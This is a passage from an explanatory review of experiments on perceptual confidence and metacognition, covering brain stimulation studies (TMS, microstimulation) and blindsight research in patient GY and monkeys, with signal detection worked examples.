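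A pulse also clicks, taps the scalp and sometimes twitches the face. Any of these could make participants less sure of their answers, so researchers compare the effects of stimulating the target site with those of stimulating a control site that should not matter for the task, often the vertex at the top of the head.

Some researchers stimulate the brain before the task instead of during it. In theta-burst stimulation, the coil delivers hundreds of pulses in under a minute, which is thought to suppress a region for up to 20 minutes. These pulses can't distract people during the task, but people have time to get used to the change and readjust their ratings. In animals, researchers can also use microstimulation, which passes a tiny current through an electrode in the brain.

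### Adding noise to the visual cortex

Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2012), in *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy but increases decision confidence*, showed people a small tilted bar for 33 milliseconds, at the spot where each person had seen phosphenes. A pulse came 100 milliseconds after the bar appeared, at 80% of the strength needed to produce a phosphene. The pulse went to the visual cortex in half the blocks and to the vertex in the other half. People reported the tilt and whether their confidence was high or low.

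Pulses to the visual cortex lowered d' in all six people in the analysis, by 0.16 on average, or about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Five of the six nevertheless reported high confidence more often, and the sixth reported it just as often as before (p = 0.01 for the group). The best-fitting model kept the average evidence the same and increased its standard deviation by about 12%.

A worked example shows why the researchers preferred extra noise to a weaker signal as an explanation. Suppose d' is 1.5 after a vertex pulse, and the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1 away from zero.

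| | Average evidence | Standard deviation | Accuracy | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex pulse | ±0.75 | 1 | 77% | 44% |
| Visual pulse, if it adds noise | ±0.75 | 1.12 | 75% | 47% |
| Visual pulse, if it weakens the signal | ±0.67 | 1 | 75% | 42% |

Both changes reduce accuracy equally, but only the extra noise raises confidence. This is variance neglect for noise that people could not see on the screen.

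The sample of six people is very small, and stimulating the two sites in separate blocks allows another explanation. The researchers had asked people to use the two ratings about equally often, so someone who found the visual blocks harder might have lowered their confidence criterion to compensate. The researchers reply that nobody reported noticing a difference, and that the gap in high-confidence answers was largest in the first pair of blocks (8.6 percentage points, then 2.1 and 3.6), whereas deliberate adjustment should have grown with practice. They accept that only mixing the two sites within a block would rule this explanation in or out.

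In each trial of *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection* (Peters, Fesi and colleagues, 2017), fourteen people saw two tilted bars in succession and received a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex during only one of them. They reported both tilts and then picked the bar that had looked more visible, so they didn't have to decide how clearly they must see a bar to call it visible.

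The pulses were stronger than in the earlier experiment and lowered d' by 1.11. The researchers compared people with two simulated observers. One discounted the evidence to allow for the noise the pulse added, while the other treated all evidence as having the usual amount of noise. On trials where neither interval contained a bar, the first should pick the interval with the pulse 43% of the time, and the second should pick it 58% of the time. People picked it 61% of the time. The researchers also fitted a model in which the amount of added noise the observer allowed for could vary, and the best fit was about 4% of the true amount.

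The 61% is only just distinguishable from 50% (p = 0.046) and comes from about 13 trials per person. When both intervals contained a bar and performance was equal, people picked the interval with the pulse 52% of the time, which did not differ reliably from either observer's prediction. The evidence that people ignored the extra noise is therefore weaker than the model comparison suggests.

People might also have picked the interval with the pulse because they felt it, or because they saw a phosphene. To test the first possibility, Peters and colleagues used a pilot experiment in which the coil had slipped slightly whenever people moved their heads. At the two later pulse times, the pulses did not impair performance, and people showed no reliable preference for either interval. Phosphenes are harder to rule out, although the researchers had set the pulse strength by how well the pulses suppressed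 vision, not by whether they produced flashes.

Other experiments on the visual cortex have found the opposite effect on awareness or confidence. In a 2005 experiment by Boyer and colleagues, strong pulses left people unaware of a bar's orientation on 61% of trials, yet they guessed it better than chance. Koenig and Ro (2019), in *Dissociations of conscious and unconscious perception in TMS-induced blindsight*, call this effect reliable. Koivisto and colleagues found that both accuracy and visibility ratings fell, in one case even with pulses too weak to cause phosphenes. In *Enhanced Awareness Followed Reversible Inhibition of Human Visual Cortex*, Allen, Dunkley and colleagues (2014) tried to reproduce the loss of awareness with theta-burst stimulation, but awareness improved.

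Rahnev and colleagues suggest that confidence rises only when the disturbance is too small to notice, because people raise their criteria when they can tell that they see worse. This explanation fits Koivisto's larger drop in accuracy, about 20 percentage points, but is harder to reconcile with the result of Peters and colleagues, whose pulses also had a large effect on performance. The disagreement makes it uncertain whether TMS mainly adds noise or weakens the signal. This uncertainty matters less for claim 1, because confidence or awareness changed, whether up or down, while the stimulus stayed the same.

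### Microstimulation in monkeys

Microstimulation allows a more precise prediction because researchers can choose neurons that respond to a known direction of motion. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, trained two monkeys to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving in one direction or the opposite one. On half the trials, the monkeys could opt out for a smaller but certain reward. The researchers stimulated 63 sites in two motion-sensitive areas with weak currents of 5 to 10 microamperes.

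Stimulation made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often, as if about 11 percentage points more of the dots had moved that way. Their confidence changed to match, with fewer opt-outs when the dots really moved in the preferred direction and more when they moved the other way. Across the sites, the shift in choices and the shift in opting out were closely correlated (r = 0.87). The effect of stimulation, estimated from the opt-outs alone, also predicted which directions the monkeys would choose.

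These results are strong evidence for claim 1, and they are consistent with a single signal driving both choice and confidence. The monkeys also had a reason to discount the stimulation, because they got no reward for the errors it caused. Instead, they leaned slightly against the preferred direction on all trials, including those without stimulation. This suggests that they could not tell which trials had the false evidence, or at least did not use that information.

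Stimulation also lowered the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by about 17% and made them opt out slightly less often when the motion was most ambiguous. Fetsch and colleagues attribute both effects to a small amount of added noise, an explanation similar to Rahnev's for TMS. In a control experiment, they added real motion to the display instead of stimulating the brain, and both effects largely disappeared.

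To test whether the monkeys were simply unwilling to opt out more often, the researchers raised the current to 75 microamperes at eight sites. The higher current activated neurons with many different preferred directions, which diluted the signal. Accuracy fell, and opting out rose from 45% to 49% of trials. The monkeys could therefore express lower confidence when stimulation damaged the evidence in this way.

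Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen later objected in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* that both this experiment and Rahnev's had inferred the added noise from behaviour. Their own neural recordings used volatile motion, so they can't confirm that a current or a magnetic pulse also makes neurons' responses more variable. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation, proposes stimulating the motion area while recording from the area where evidence accumulates. A researcher who simulates TMS in an artificial network can read the changed signal directly.

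*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT* (2018) describes experiments that used light to silence small groups of motion-sensitive neurons in two monkeys. Silencing neurons, like exciting them, affected both choices and confidence, but the effects weakened within each session, probably because later brain areas adjusted how they used the remaining signals. Finding no effect of stimulation is therefore weak evidence that a region plays no part, particularly if the researcher averages over a long session.

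### Stimulating areas that prepare the response

Stimulating the sensory cortex changes the evidence used for both the choice and confidence. To find out whether confidence also depends on a later stage of processing, researchers need a site where stimulation changes confidence but not accuracy.

Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, stimulated the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. Participants gave one answer with the left hand and the other with the right, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers delivered a single pulse to one side of the brain, either 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared or just after the answer. Because each side mainly controls the opposite hand, the pulse disturbed the hand that gave the answer on some trials and the unused hand on others.

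In the first experiment, 17 people judged which side of the screen contained a grating. In the second, the grating was central to rule out an effect on attention to one side, and 18 people judged whether it was horizontal or vertical. Accuracy did not depend reliably on which hand the pulse disturbed, but confidence did. The table, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates, shows how confidence ratings changed when a pulse before the answer disturbed the unused hand instead of the answering hand.

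| | Confidence in correct answers | Confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| Second experiment | −0.19 | +0.13 |

Fleming and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that the pulse boosted the evidence for the answer the person did not give, but this should have lowered confidence in errors too, and the estimated change was an increase. The other is that the pulse made the ratings noisier, which would lower confidence in correct answers and raise confidence in errors. This explanation also fits the fall in metacognitive efficiency when the pulse disturbed the unused hand (p = 0.02).

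Pulses to the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, had no such effect in another 17 people, although they changed response times in much the same way. The effect on confidence was therefore not just a result of disturbed movement. The motor cortex may still matter in other tasks, because Hobot, Koculak and colleagues (2020), in *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation-Induced Motor Cortex Activity Influences Visual Awareness Judgments*, found that stimulating it influenced people's ratings of how clearly they had seen a stimulus. People gave these ratings before identifying the stimulus, so the ratings differed from Fleming's confidence ratings in both timing and meaning.

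### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex is the leading candidate for the site of a separate confidence process, because activity there rises and falls with confidence. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues reported that disrupting it impaired people's knowledge of their own accuracy. Twenty people judged whether a diamond had appeared to the left or right of a square and rated how clearly they had seen the shapes. A staircase kept accuracy near 75%. Meta-d' fell by about 0.4 relative to d' after theta-burst stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, compared with sham stimulation.

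In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) could not replicate this. Their first experiment compared 12 people who had prefrontal stimulation with 12 who had vertex stimulation, and the difference was 0.06 in the opposite direction to the original effect. In their second, meta-d' relative to d' rose by an average of 0.07 after prefrontal stimulation in the 17 people they analysed. Their individual results give a standard error of about 0.13, so a true fall of 0.4 is hard to reconcile with these data.

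The second experiment also showed how unstable the measure is. Seven people's scores changed by at least 0.4 after prefrontal stimulation, but four of the seven improved. Six of the seven scores then changed by a similar amount after vertex stimulation.

Much of the dispute is about which participants to include. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone whose hit rate or false-alarm rate, for either the choice or the ratings, was below 5% or above 95%. Near these extremes, small differences in the data have large effects on d' and meta-d', since z is 1.6 for a rate of 95%, 2.3 for 99% and infinite for 100%. This rule would have excluded 13 of Rounis's 20 participants. When Bor and colleagues restored the participants they had excluded from their own study, the prefrontal group did significantly worse than the vertex group (one-sided p = 0.037), but mainly because the vertex group had improved.

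Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition*, argue that the replication's design was poorly suited to finding an effect. They also use simulations to argue that the exclusions did not protect against false positives. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor's group maintain that there is no reliable effect. The exclusions certainly reduced the replication's statistical power, but the original result is not strong enough to outweigh the replication. Rounis's participants could also easily have told real stimulation from sham, because prefrontal pulses often make the face twitch. But Bor's participants rated confidence instead of visibility, so an effect specific to visibility remains possible.

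Later experiments have also found effects in both directions. In 2016, Rahnev and colleagues found that a longer theta-burst protocol, aimed further forward, improved metacognition. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex* reports that stimulation made people worse at knowing when they had judged a face's orientation correctly, but not when they had judged its emotion. If that difference is real, it is evidence against a general disturbance from the pulses, which should have affected both judgements.

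### Lower and higher confidence at the same accuracy

Average confidence may be easier to influence than meta-d'. Shekhar and Rahnev tested this in 2018 with pulses during the task, so that people had little time to readjust their ratings. *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition* (Shekhar, 2021), a thesis on the same experiment, covers 18 people who judged the tilt of a grating and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 with a single key press. The researchers delivered three pulses, at 250, 350 and 450 milliseconds after the grating appeared, to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior prefrontal cortex or, as a control, an area that processes touch. They used each person's brain scan to place the coil, whereas Rounis and Bor had measured 5 centimetres forward from the motor spot.

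Pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal site lowered confidence by 0.09 points compared with the control site (p = 0.005), with no reliable change in accuracy. A weaker sensory signal is unlikely to explain this. In Shekhar's simulated observer, weakening the signal enough to lower confidence by 0.09 would also lower accuracy by about four percentage points, a drop that should have been detectable with 240 trials per person at each site. However, confidence did not differ significantly between the two prefrontal sites, so the result only weakly supports a special role for the dorsolateral one.

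Shekhar proposes that the dorsolateral cortex reads out the strength of the sensory evidence and passes it on, and that pulses reduce this readout. In the simulation, they subtract 0.072 from the strength of the evidence before the observer rates her confidence. With x as the evidence for the choice, e as later noise and c as a confidence criterion, she gives the higher rating when

|x| − 0.072 + e > c

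But this is the same as

|x| + e > c + 0.072

Except on trials with almost no evidence, a weaker readout and a stricter criterion therefore predict the same ratings. The experiment can't show whether the pulses disturbed a signal about the evidence or made people more reluctant to give high ratings.

In 2023, Xue and colleagues found instead that single pulses to the right dorsolateral cortex raised confidence compared with vertex stimulation, again without changing accuracy. The timing of the pulse made no difference between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the region passes on the strength of the evidence, because disrupting it should then lower confidence. A criterion that can shift in either direction could explain both results. Three pulses might also suppress a region that one pulse excites, but this can't be determined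 from ratings alone.

Anterior pulses did not change average confidence or overall metacognitive efficiency. However, efficiency rose by 0.22 from the first half of each block to the second (p = 0.03), while it fell slightly at the other sites. Shekhar analyzed the halves separately only after finding no overall effect, so the result needs replication. To reproduce the rise, the simulation also has to cut the noise in confidence from 0.75 to 0.10, a surprisingly large improvement for a brief disruption. Shekhar suggests that the anterior cortex normally mixes other factors, such as recent ratings, into confidence, and that the pulses temporarily keep these out.

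### The argument from the site of stimulation

If choice and confidence were both based entirely on the same signal, with fixed criteria, disturbing that signal would usually affect both. A site where stimulation changes only confidence would then belong to a later stage. The table gives the simplest explanation for the main result at each site.

| Site | Accuracy | Confidence | Simplest explanation |
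|---|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex, weak pulse | lower | higher | more noise in one shared signal |
| Motion areas in monkeys, weak current | biased towards one direction | shifts with the choice | false evidence in one shared signal |
| Premotor cortex | unchanged | less informative | noise added to confidence alone |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | unchanged | lower or higher | a shifted confidence criterion |

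The argument has a gap, because a change to a shared signal can affect confidence alone. If stimulation scales signal and noise together, as in the box with two light sensors, it changes confidence but not d'. Prefrontal pulses might do this indirectly, since TMS affects connected areas and the prefrontal cortex sends signals back to the visual cortex. Control sites don't rule this out, because they have different connections. Recording visual cortex activity during prefrontal stimulation would be a better test.

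Scaling can't explain the premotor result, though, because it leaves meta-d' equal to d', whereas the premotor pulses lowered meta-d' relative to d'. The premotor experiments are therefore better evidence for a later stage than the change in average confidence after prefrontal stimulation, even though the prefrontal cortex is the more popular candidate for that stage.

Noise that enters after the choice would lower metacognitive efficiency even if the later stage only turned the evidence into a confidence rating from 1 to 4. The premotor result therefore doesn't establish claim 3, which requires an estimate of reliability. It also doesn't clearly support claim 2, because the observer could still apply the same rule to a noisier copy of the evidence.

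Stimulating the visual system can also affect accuracy and metacognition separately. Di Gregorio and colleagues (2022) applied rhythmic TMS over the back of the head to influence alpha waves, which are brain rhythms of about ten cycles per second. Lin, Shukla and colleagues (2021), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation entrains alpha oscillatory activity in occipital cortex*, had shown that these waves can synchronize with such pulses. Speeding up or slowing down the waves before the stimulus changed accuracy but not confidence. Changing the size of the waves affected how well confidence separated right from wrong answers, but not accuracy.

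A selective effect on metacognition therefore doesn't require stimulation of the prefrontal cortex. The effect may still arise elsewhere, since the altered waves could change the input to later areas. *Human perceptual and metacognitive decision-making rely on distinct brain networks* targeted connections instead of single sites, repeatedly stimulating pairs of areas in quick succession to strengthen the pathway between them. Strengthening the pathway from a motion area back to the early visual cortex improved motion sensitivity, while strengthening one from the parietal cortex improved metacognitive efficiency. Each procedure improved one ability and not the other, so a general effect of stimulation is unlikely to explain the results.

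Error detection comes closer to what claim 3 describes. In 2014, Harty and colleagues used direct-current stimulation, which passes a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp and makes neurons somewhat more or less likely to fire. In groups of 24 older adults, stimulation over the right dorsolateral cortex increased the share of their own errors they noticed, and the result held in a second experiment. Stimulation on the left did not. The plain first-order model can't account for people noticing their errors, but the postdecisional model can explain the improvement if the current helped people use evidence that arrived after they had responded.

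## Comparing seeing and blind fields in blindsight

When an injury destroys part of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, people usually say they are blind in the matching part of their visual field. Some of them can still guess well above chance where a light flashed there or which way a bar moved, an ability Lawrence Weiskrantz named blindsight. Because the same person often has both a blind field and a seeing field, researchers can test whether confidence differs between the two when accuracy is the same.

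### Patients DB and GY

Weiskrantz's first patient, DB, had damage on the right side of the brain and reported seeing nothing on his left. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the early experiments. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, he was only slightly better than chance. When he pointed instead, he was clearly accurate, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one.

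Most of the evidence on confidence comes from another patient, GY. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, and he says he has lost all vision to his right. *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) reports that in some conditions he still judges the direction of motion there almost perfectly. He is also sometimes aware of stimuli there. When Kentridge and colleagues told him where a black circle would flash, he picked the correct one of two time intervals on 97 to 98% of trials at two of the locations, and reported awareness on 62 to 65%. The case for a dissociation rests mainly on faint patterns that are still or slow-moving, which he rarely reports seeing.

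GY may not be typical. Phillips mentions two patients with complete damage to the relevant cortex who almost always report seeing stimuli in their "blind" fields, and do so confidently.

### Betting on a guess

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked GY to report whether a faint grating was present, then bet one or two units of money that he was right. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he was right on 70% of trials but bet high after only 48% of his correct answers. When he was aware of the stimulus, he bet high. The researchers concluded that in the blind field he did not know his answers were correct.

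The 48% shows that he bet cautiously, but whether his bets were informative also depends on how often he bet high after errors. Healthy volunteers in the same study judged whether strings of letters obeyed a hidden rule. They were right 81% of the time, but bet high after only 45% of correct answers and 32% of errors. Although they bet too low for their accuracy, their bets still carried some information about whether they were right. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) argues that the statistical test Persaud's team used could not accommodate this kind of partial dependence.

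A person can also bet low simply because she dislikes losing. At 70% correct, a stake of 2 earns 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8 units per trial on average, and a stake of 1 earns 0.4. GY should therefore have bet high every time, even if he had no idea which of his answers were right. But suppose a loss hurts λ times as much as an equal gain pleases. With p as the chance of being correct, a high bet is then worthwhile only when

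p > λ / (1 + λ)

If λ is 2, a loss-averse person needs a 67% chance of being right to bet high. If λ is 2.5, she needs 71%, so if she knew only that she was right 70% of the time, she would always bet low. Loss aversion thus acts as a strict confidence criterion. Loss aversion alone can't explain why GY bet high when he was aware of the stimulus, but a loss-averse person would also raise her bets when the evidence was stronger.

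*Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) describes Schurger and Sher's proposal for keeping risk aversion from affecting wagers. The participant chooses whether her own answer or a coin flip will decide the payout, so a cautious choice no longer means a smaller stake. Dienes and Seth tested a similar "no-loss" method in the letter-string task. Risk-averse people made lower ordinary wagers, but risk aversion did not affect their no-loss bets or verbal confidence ratings.

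Clifford and colleagues raised a more basic problem by showing that a model with a single sensory signal could reproduce GY's choices and bets. Persaud replied that GY would then have used the same information profitably for his choices but not for his bets, and that this is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness. However, a strict criterion for betting high would explain it just as well.

### Equal accuracy in the two fields

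A fairer test compares GY's seeing field with his blind field. In 2011, Persaud and colleagues showed weaker stimuli in the seeing field so that he discriminated equally well in both. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (Michel and Lau, 2021) reports the results, which distinguish three meanings of "lack of awareness".

| What may be missing | Measure | GY's blind field compared with his seeing field |
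|---|---|---|
| High confidence | share of high bets | about equal |
| Informative confidence | link between high bets and accuracy | weaker |
| Visual experience | reports of awareness | 3% against 43% |

Low confidence in a blind field would support claim 1, because the stimuli there are stronger and an observer who based her confidence on stimulus strength would be more confident there. But a patient also knows which side is blind and may give low ratings to anything that appears there, much as an observer in an attention experiment can respond to the arrows. GY did not bet lower in his blind field when accuracy was matched. Michel and Lau suggest he knew that he generally did well there, which he could have learned from years of experiments.

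GY's uninformative confidence in the blind field bears on claims 2 and 3. If his choices and bets had used the same signal with fixed criteria, his bets should have followed his accuracy equally well in both fields. A general reluctance to bet can't explain the difference, since he bet high equally often in both. The bets may have drawn on other information, as claim 2 allows, or a separate monitoring process may have lost its input, as claim 3 suggests. A betting criterion that varied from trial to trial would also produce the difference, without requiring either claim.

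The three claims are all about confidence, so a lack of experience does not bear directly on them. GY reported awareness far less often in his blind field but bet just as readily there, so his bets can't substitute for his reports of experience. *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* makes this distinction in its title.

### Detecting a stimulus and choosing between two

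GY's denials might come only from a strict criterion. Campion, Latto and Smith made this argument about blindsight in 1983, and Azzopardi and Cowey later measured GY's criterion. In a yes-no task, GY said whether he saw anything, and in a forced-choice task, he said which of two intervals contained a stimulus. Phillips reports a criterion c of 1.87 in the yes-no task, a strong bias toward answering "no", and one close to zero in the forced-choice task.

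An observer whose signal has a d' of 1 can seem almost completely blind in a yes/no task but perform well above chance in forced choice. If her criterion c is 1.87, she says "yes" to 9% of stimuli and 1% of blanks. In two-interval forced choice, she only has to pick the interval with more evidence, and with the same signal she is right 76% of the time.

Forced choice should also give a higher d' than the yes-no task, even for an observer without any bias. The difference between the two intervals averages +d' when the stimulus comes first and −d' when it comes second. Each interval adds its own noise, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2, and

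forced-choice d' = 2d' / √2 = √2 × yes-no d'

In 1997, Azzopardi and Cowey found that this rule held for GY's seeing field but not for still patterns in his blind field, where his forced-choice performance was better than the rule predicts from his yes-no performance. They estimated sensitivity using a range of criteria, so a strict criterion alone can't explain the gap. The rule did hold for moving stimuli in his blind field.

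They later suggested that GY's criterion for still patterns might be unstable. If the criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, the variance in the yes-no task doubles, which lowers a true d' of 1 to a measured 0.71. This variation doesn't affect forced choice, where the observer compares the intervals with each other.

Brogaard and Gatzia argue in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* that forced choice rules out response bias as an explanation of blindsight. This holds for GY's choices, which show that information from his blind field influences what he chooses. But his reports of seeing nothing still depend on his criterion for saying that he sees something.

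### Criteria left over from before the injury

In *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight*, Ko and Lau (2012) try to give a single explanation for why patients have a strict detection criterion, low confidence, confidence that poorly predicts accuracy, and a lower detection d' than their forced choices imply. They propose that the injury weakens the internal signal, but patients keep using criteria suited to the signal they had before.

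For example, suppose a light once produced average evidence of 4 and a blank produced 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the best criterion was 2. If the light now produces only 1, an observer who keeps the old criterion will say "yes" to 16% of lights and 2% of blanks, but would still be right 76% of the time in a forced choice.

A weaker signal alone doesn't explain low confidence in the blind field at matched accuracy, because the researcher has weakened the signal in the seeing field too. The account works only if the injury also shrinks the noise, as turning down the amplifier does in the box with two light sensors. In the table, the observer reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1 unit away from zero.

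| | Average evidence | Standard deviation | Accuracy | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing field, weak stimulus | ±0.5 | 1 | 69% | 38% |
| Blind field, strong stimulus | ±0.25 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

This is variance neglect in the opposite direction from the attention experiments, so it supports only claim 1. The few blind-field responses given high confidence would still be correct 92% of the time, so stale criteria lower confidence but leave it informative. Ko and Lau explain the other two features with a model in which the patient tries to relearn her criterion. After a sudden, large loss of sensitivity, the criterion keeps moving instead of settling, which would lower detection d' and make her ratings less informative.

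Phillips objects to this account because, if internal evidence already measures how likely a stimulus is, a weaker signal and a noisier one are the same, and the idea of a criterion stuck at an old signal strength no longer makes sense. He also considers the learning rule unjustified and suspects that the instability comes partly from how the model handles infinite values. *Deflating inflation* objects that Ko and Lau simply assume that criteria and ratings reveal what patients experience. This objection weakens their account as a theory of experience, but not as a theory of confidence.

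The account also predicts low confidence in the blind field, but when accuracy was matched, GY bet as much there as in the seeing field. The account could still be right if his bets reflected what he had learned about his success rate. Confidence ratings from patients who had never had feedback on their performance in the blind field would test this.

### Monkeys with the same damage

In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) removed the primary visual cortex on one side in two monkeys and gave them two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a spot appeared in one of two places and the monkey looked towards it. In the yes-no task, the spot appeared on only some trials, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still when there was no spot. Both tasks used identical spots, and a control used faint spots in the seeing field.

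| | Forced choice, correct | Yes-no, expected hits | Yes-no, actual hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey T, blind field | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| Monkey A, blind field | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Monkey T, faint spots in seeing field | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Monkey A, faint spots in seeing field | 91% | 82% | 84% |

The expected figures assume that a monkey that misses the spot guesses its location correctly half the time. The monkeys detected far fewer spots than their forced choices implied only in the blind field, so the gap does not occur with faint stimuli in general.

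To separate sensitivity from bias, the researchers varied how often the spot appeared, which made the monkeys more or less ready to look. Sensitivity in the blind field was still lower in the yes-no task. The monkeys' bias there was towards "yes", clearly in monkey T and less certainly in monkey A (p = 0.065). A reluctance to say "yes" therefore can't explain their misses, though an unstable criterion still could.

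GY had the opposite bias, towards "no", but he was describing his awareness, while the monkeys were trying to earn juice. His bias disappeared when he had to guess whenever he was unsure, so it seems to depend on the question. The loss of detection sensitivity appears in both species. Yoshida and Isa did not measure the monkeys' confidence, so their results don't show whether it was low or uninformative.

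### Degraded sight or unconscious perception

Phillips argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, which patients report too cautiously. His best evidence is that their reports depend on what they are asked. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white spot at many places in GY's blind field. He almost never responded when they told him to press a key if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of the field when they told him to press it if he was aware of something.

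The rating scale matters too. Patient SL first labelled each stimulus "seen" or "guessed", then used a four-step scale of clarity. Some of her "guesses" had included weak experiences. When she reported no experience at all, her answers were no better than chance.

Phillips also rejects the inference from matched accuracy, because people can be equally accurate while seeing different things. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from its position, and someone who can't recognise shapes can tell from its colour. Likewise, GY may notice only that something stands out in his blind field, without seeing an object, shape or colour, and so may hesitate to call it seeing. GY compares moving stimuli to a black shadow on a black background. Phillips adds that GY has taken part in blindsight research since early adulthood and may have reasons to describe himself as blind.

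Michel and Lau accept that patients are sometimes aware of something, but doubt that this awareness explains the patients' performance, because a patient can't work out which way a line was tilted from a vague sense that something happened. They point out that SL performed at chance in four of her five tasks but reported awareness more than half the time. GY's tiredness or general caution should have affected both fields in the 2011 experiment, and it is unclear why his expectations about his blindness would lower his reports of awareness but not his bets.

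They also distinguish two kinds of criterion. A response criterion determines when someone says "yes", and money or instructions can shift it. A perceptual criterion determines how much sensory activity it takes to produce any experience. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, but people don't then see a faint elephant. If blindsight patients have a very strict perceptual criterion, they are correct when they deny seeing anything, even though a signal is present.

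Signal detection theory can't distinguish perceptual from response criteria using choices alone, so Michel and Lau cite experiments that manipulated the brain directly. Jin and Glickfeld used light to alter activity in the primary visual cortex of mice, which shifted the criterion with little effect on sensitivity. They did this unpredictably from one presentation to the next, so the mice had no time to change strategy. The experiment makes it plausible that some criterion shifts are perceptual, but doesn't show that GY's was. The effect of changing "see" to "aware" is better evidence for a response criterion, because a change in wording is unlikely to alter what GY sees. Michel and Lau reply that he may have learned to notice side effects of the stimulus, such as his own eye movements.

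GY's unstable criterion for still patterns doesn't settle the matter either. Phillips suggests that GY has had no everyday practice with such patterns in his blind field, while Michel and Lau suggest that he has no experience of them on which to base a criterion. There is no good evidence on how much he uses his blind field for still or moving things in daily life.

Both sides can therefore accept a single signal with a strict criterion but disagree about whether a signal below that criterion is conscious. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, Phillips argues that better measurements won't resolve this without agreement on how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness. The dispute matters less for confidence, because confidence could depend on the internal signal under either kind of criterion, as claim 1 requires.

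### Attempts to produce the pattern in healthy people

Lau and Passingham (2006) used visual masking to look for a milder form of blindsight, "relative blindsight". People identified a target, either a square or a diamond, that was followed by a surrounding shape, the mask. As the delay before the mask grows, accuracy first falls and then recovers, so two delays can give equal accuracy. At delays of 33 and 104 milliseconds, people identified the target equally well but reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay.

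Jannati and Di Lollo (2012), in *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, replicated the difference but attributed it to what people saw at each delay. At the shorter delay, the target and mask fuse into one object. People can still work out which target it contains, but are reluctant to say they saw the target itself. At the longer delay, they see two separate objects. The two delays were therefore matched for accuracy but not for the visual impression on which people based their reports. *Who's afraid of response bias?* defends the earlier finding against a similar charge of response bias and warns that trying to eliminate all criterion effects can also mislead, since some of them may reflect differences in experience.

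Peters and Lau (2015) tested healthy people without relying on their reports of seeing. Participants viewed two masked intervals, one of which sometimes contained no grating. They judged the tilt in both and bet on the judgement they trusted more. If participants could identify a grating's tilt but bet on it no more often than on a blank, they would be performing well without knowing it. Brogaard and Gatzia report that the gap between accuracy and betting was no larger than an ideal observer would show.

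Even an ideal observer can be much better at judging a grating's tilt than at telling the grating from a blank. Suppose a grating gives tilt evidence of ±0.5 and a blank gives 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal observer bets on the interval whose evidence is further from zero. She judges the tilt correctly on 69% of gratings but bets on the grating only 54% of the time, because blanks often produce strong evidence by chance and she can't tell that it is noise. Betting on the grating close to 50% of the time is therefore weak evidence of unconscious perception unless the rate is below the ideal observer's.

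Failing to find blindsight in healthy people isn't evidence against it in patients, because patients' visual systems have changed. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel also argues that many tests set too strict a standard for classifying perception as unconscious. Still, masking has not reliably reproduced GY's pattern, and *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness* notes that early reports of blindsight-like effects in healthy observers proved hard to replicate.

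### Blind insight

The opposite pattern is informative confidence in choices that are no better than guesses. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) looked for it in 450 people who judged whether letter strings obeyed a set of rules and rated their confidence. To avoid regression to the mean, they used some of each person's answers to identify the people who performed at chance, then analysed those people's remaining answers. Accuracy in these answers was still at chance, but confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

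This can't happen in the simple bell-curve model. If d' is 0, each value of x is just as likely when one answer is correct as when the other is, so no threshold on x can separate right answers from wrong ones. *I just dropped in (to see what condition my condition was in)* (2014), a blog post about the study, concludes that confidence must use additional information or substantially transform the original signal. Either would support claim 2 more directly than any of GY's results do.

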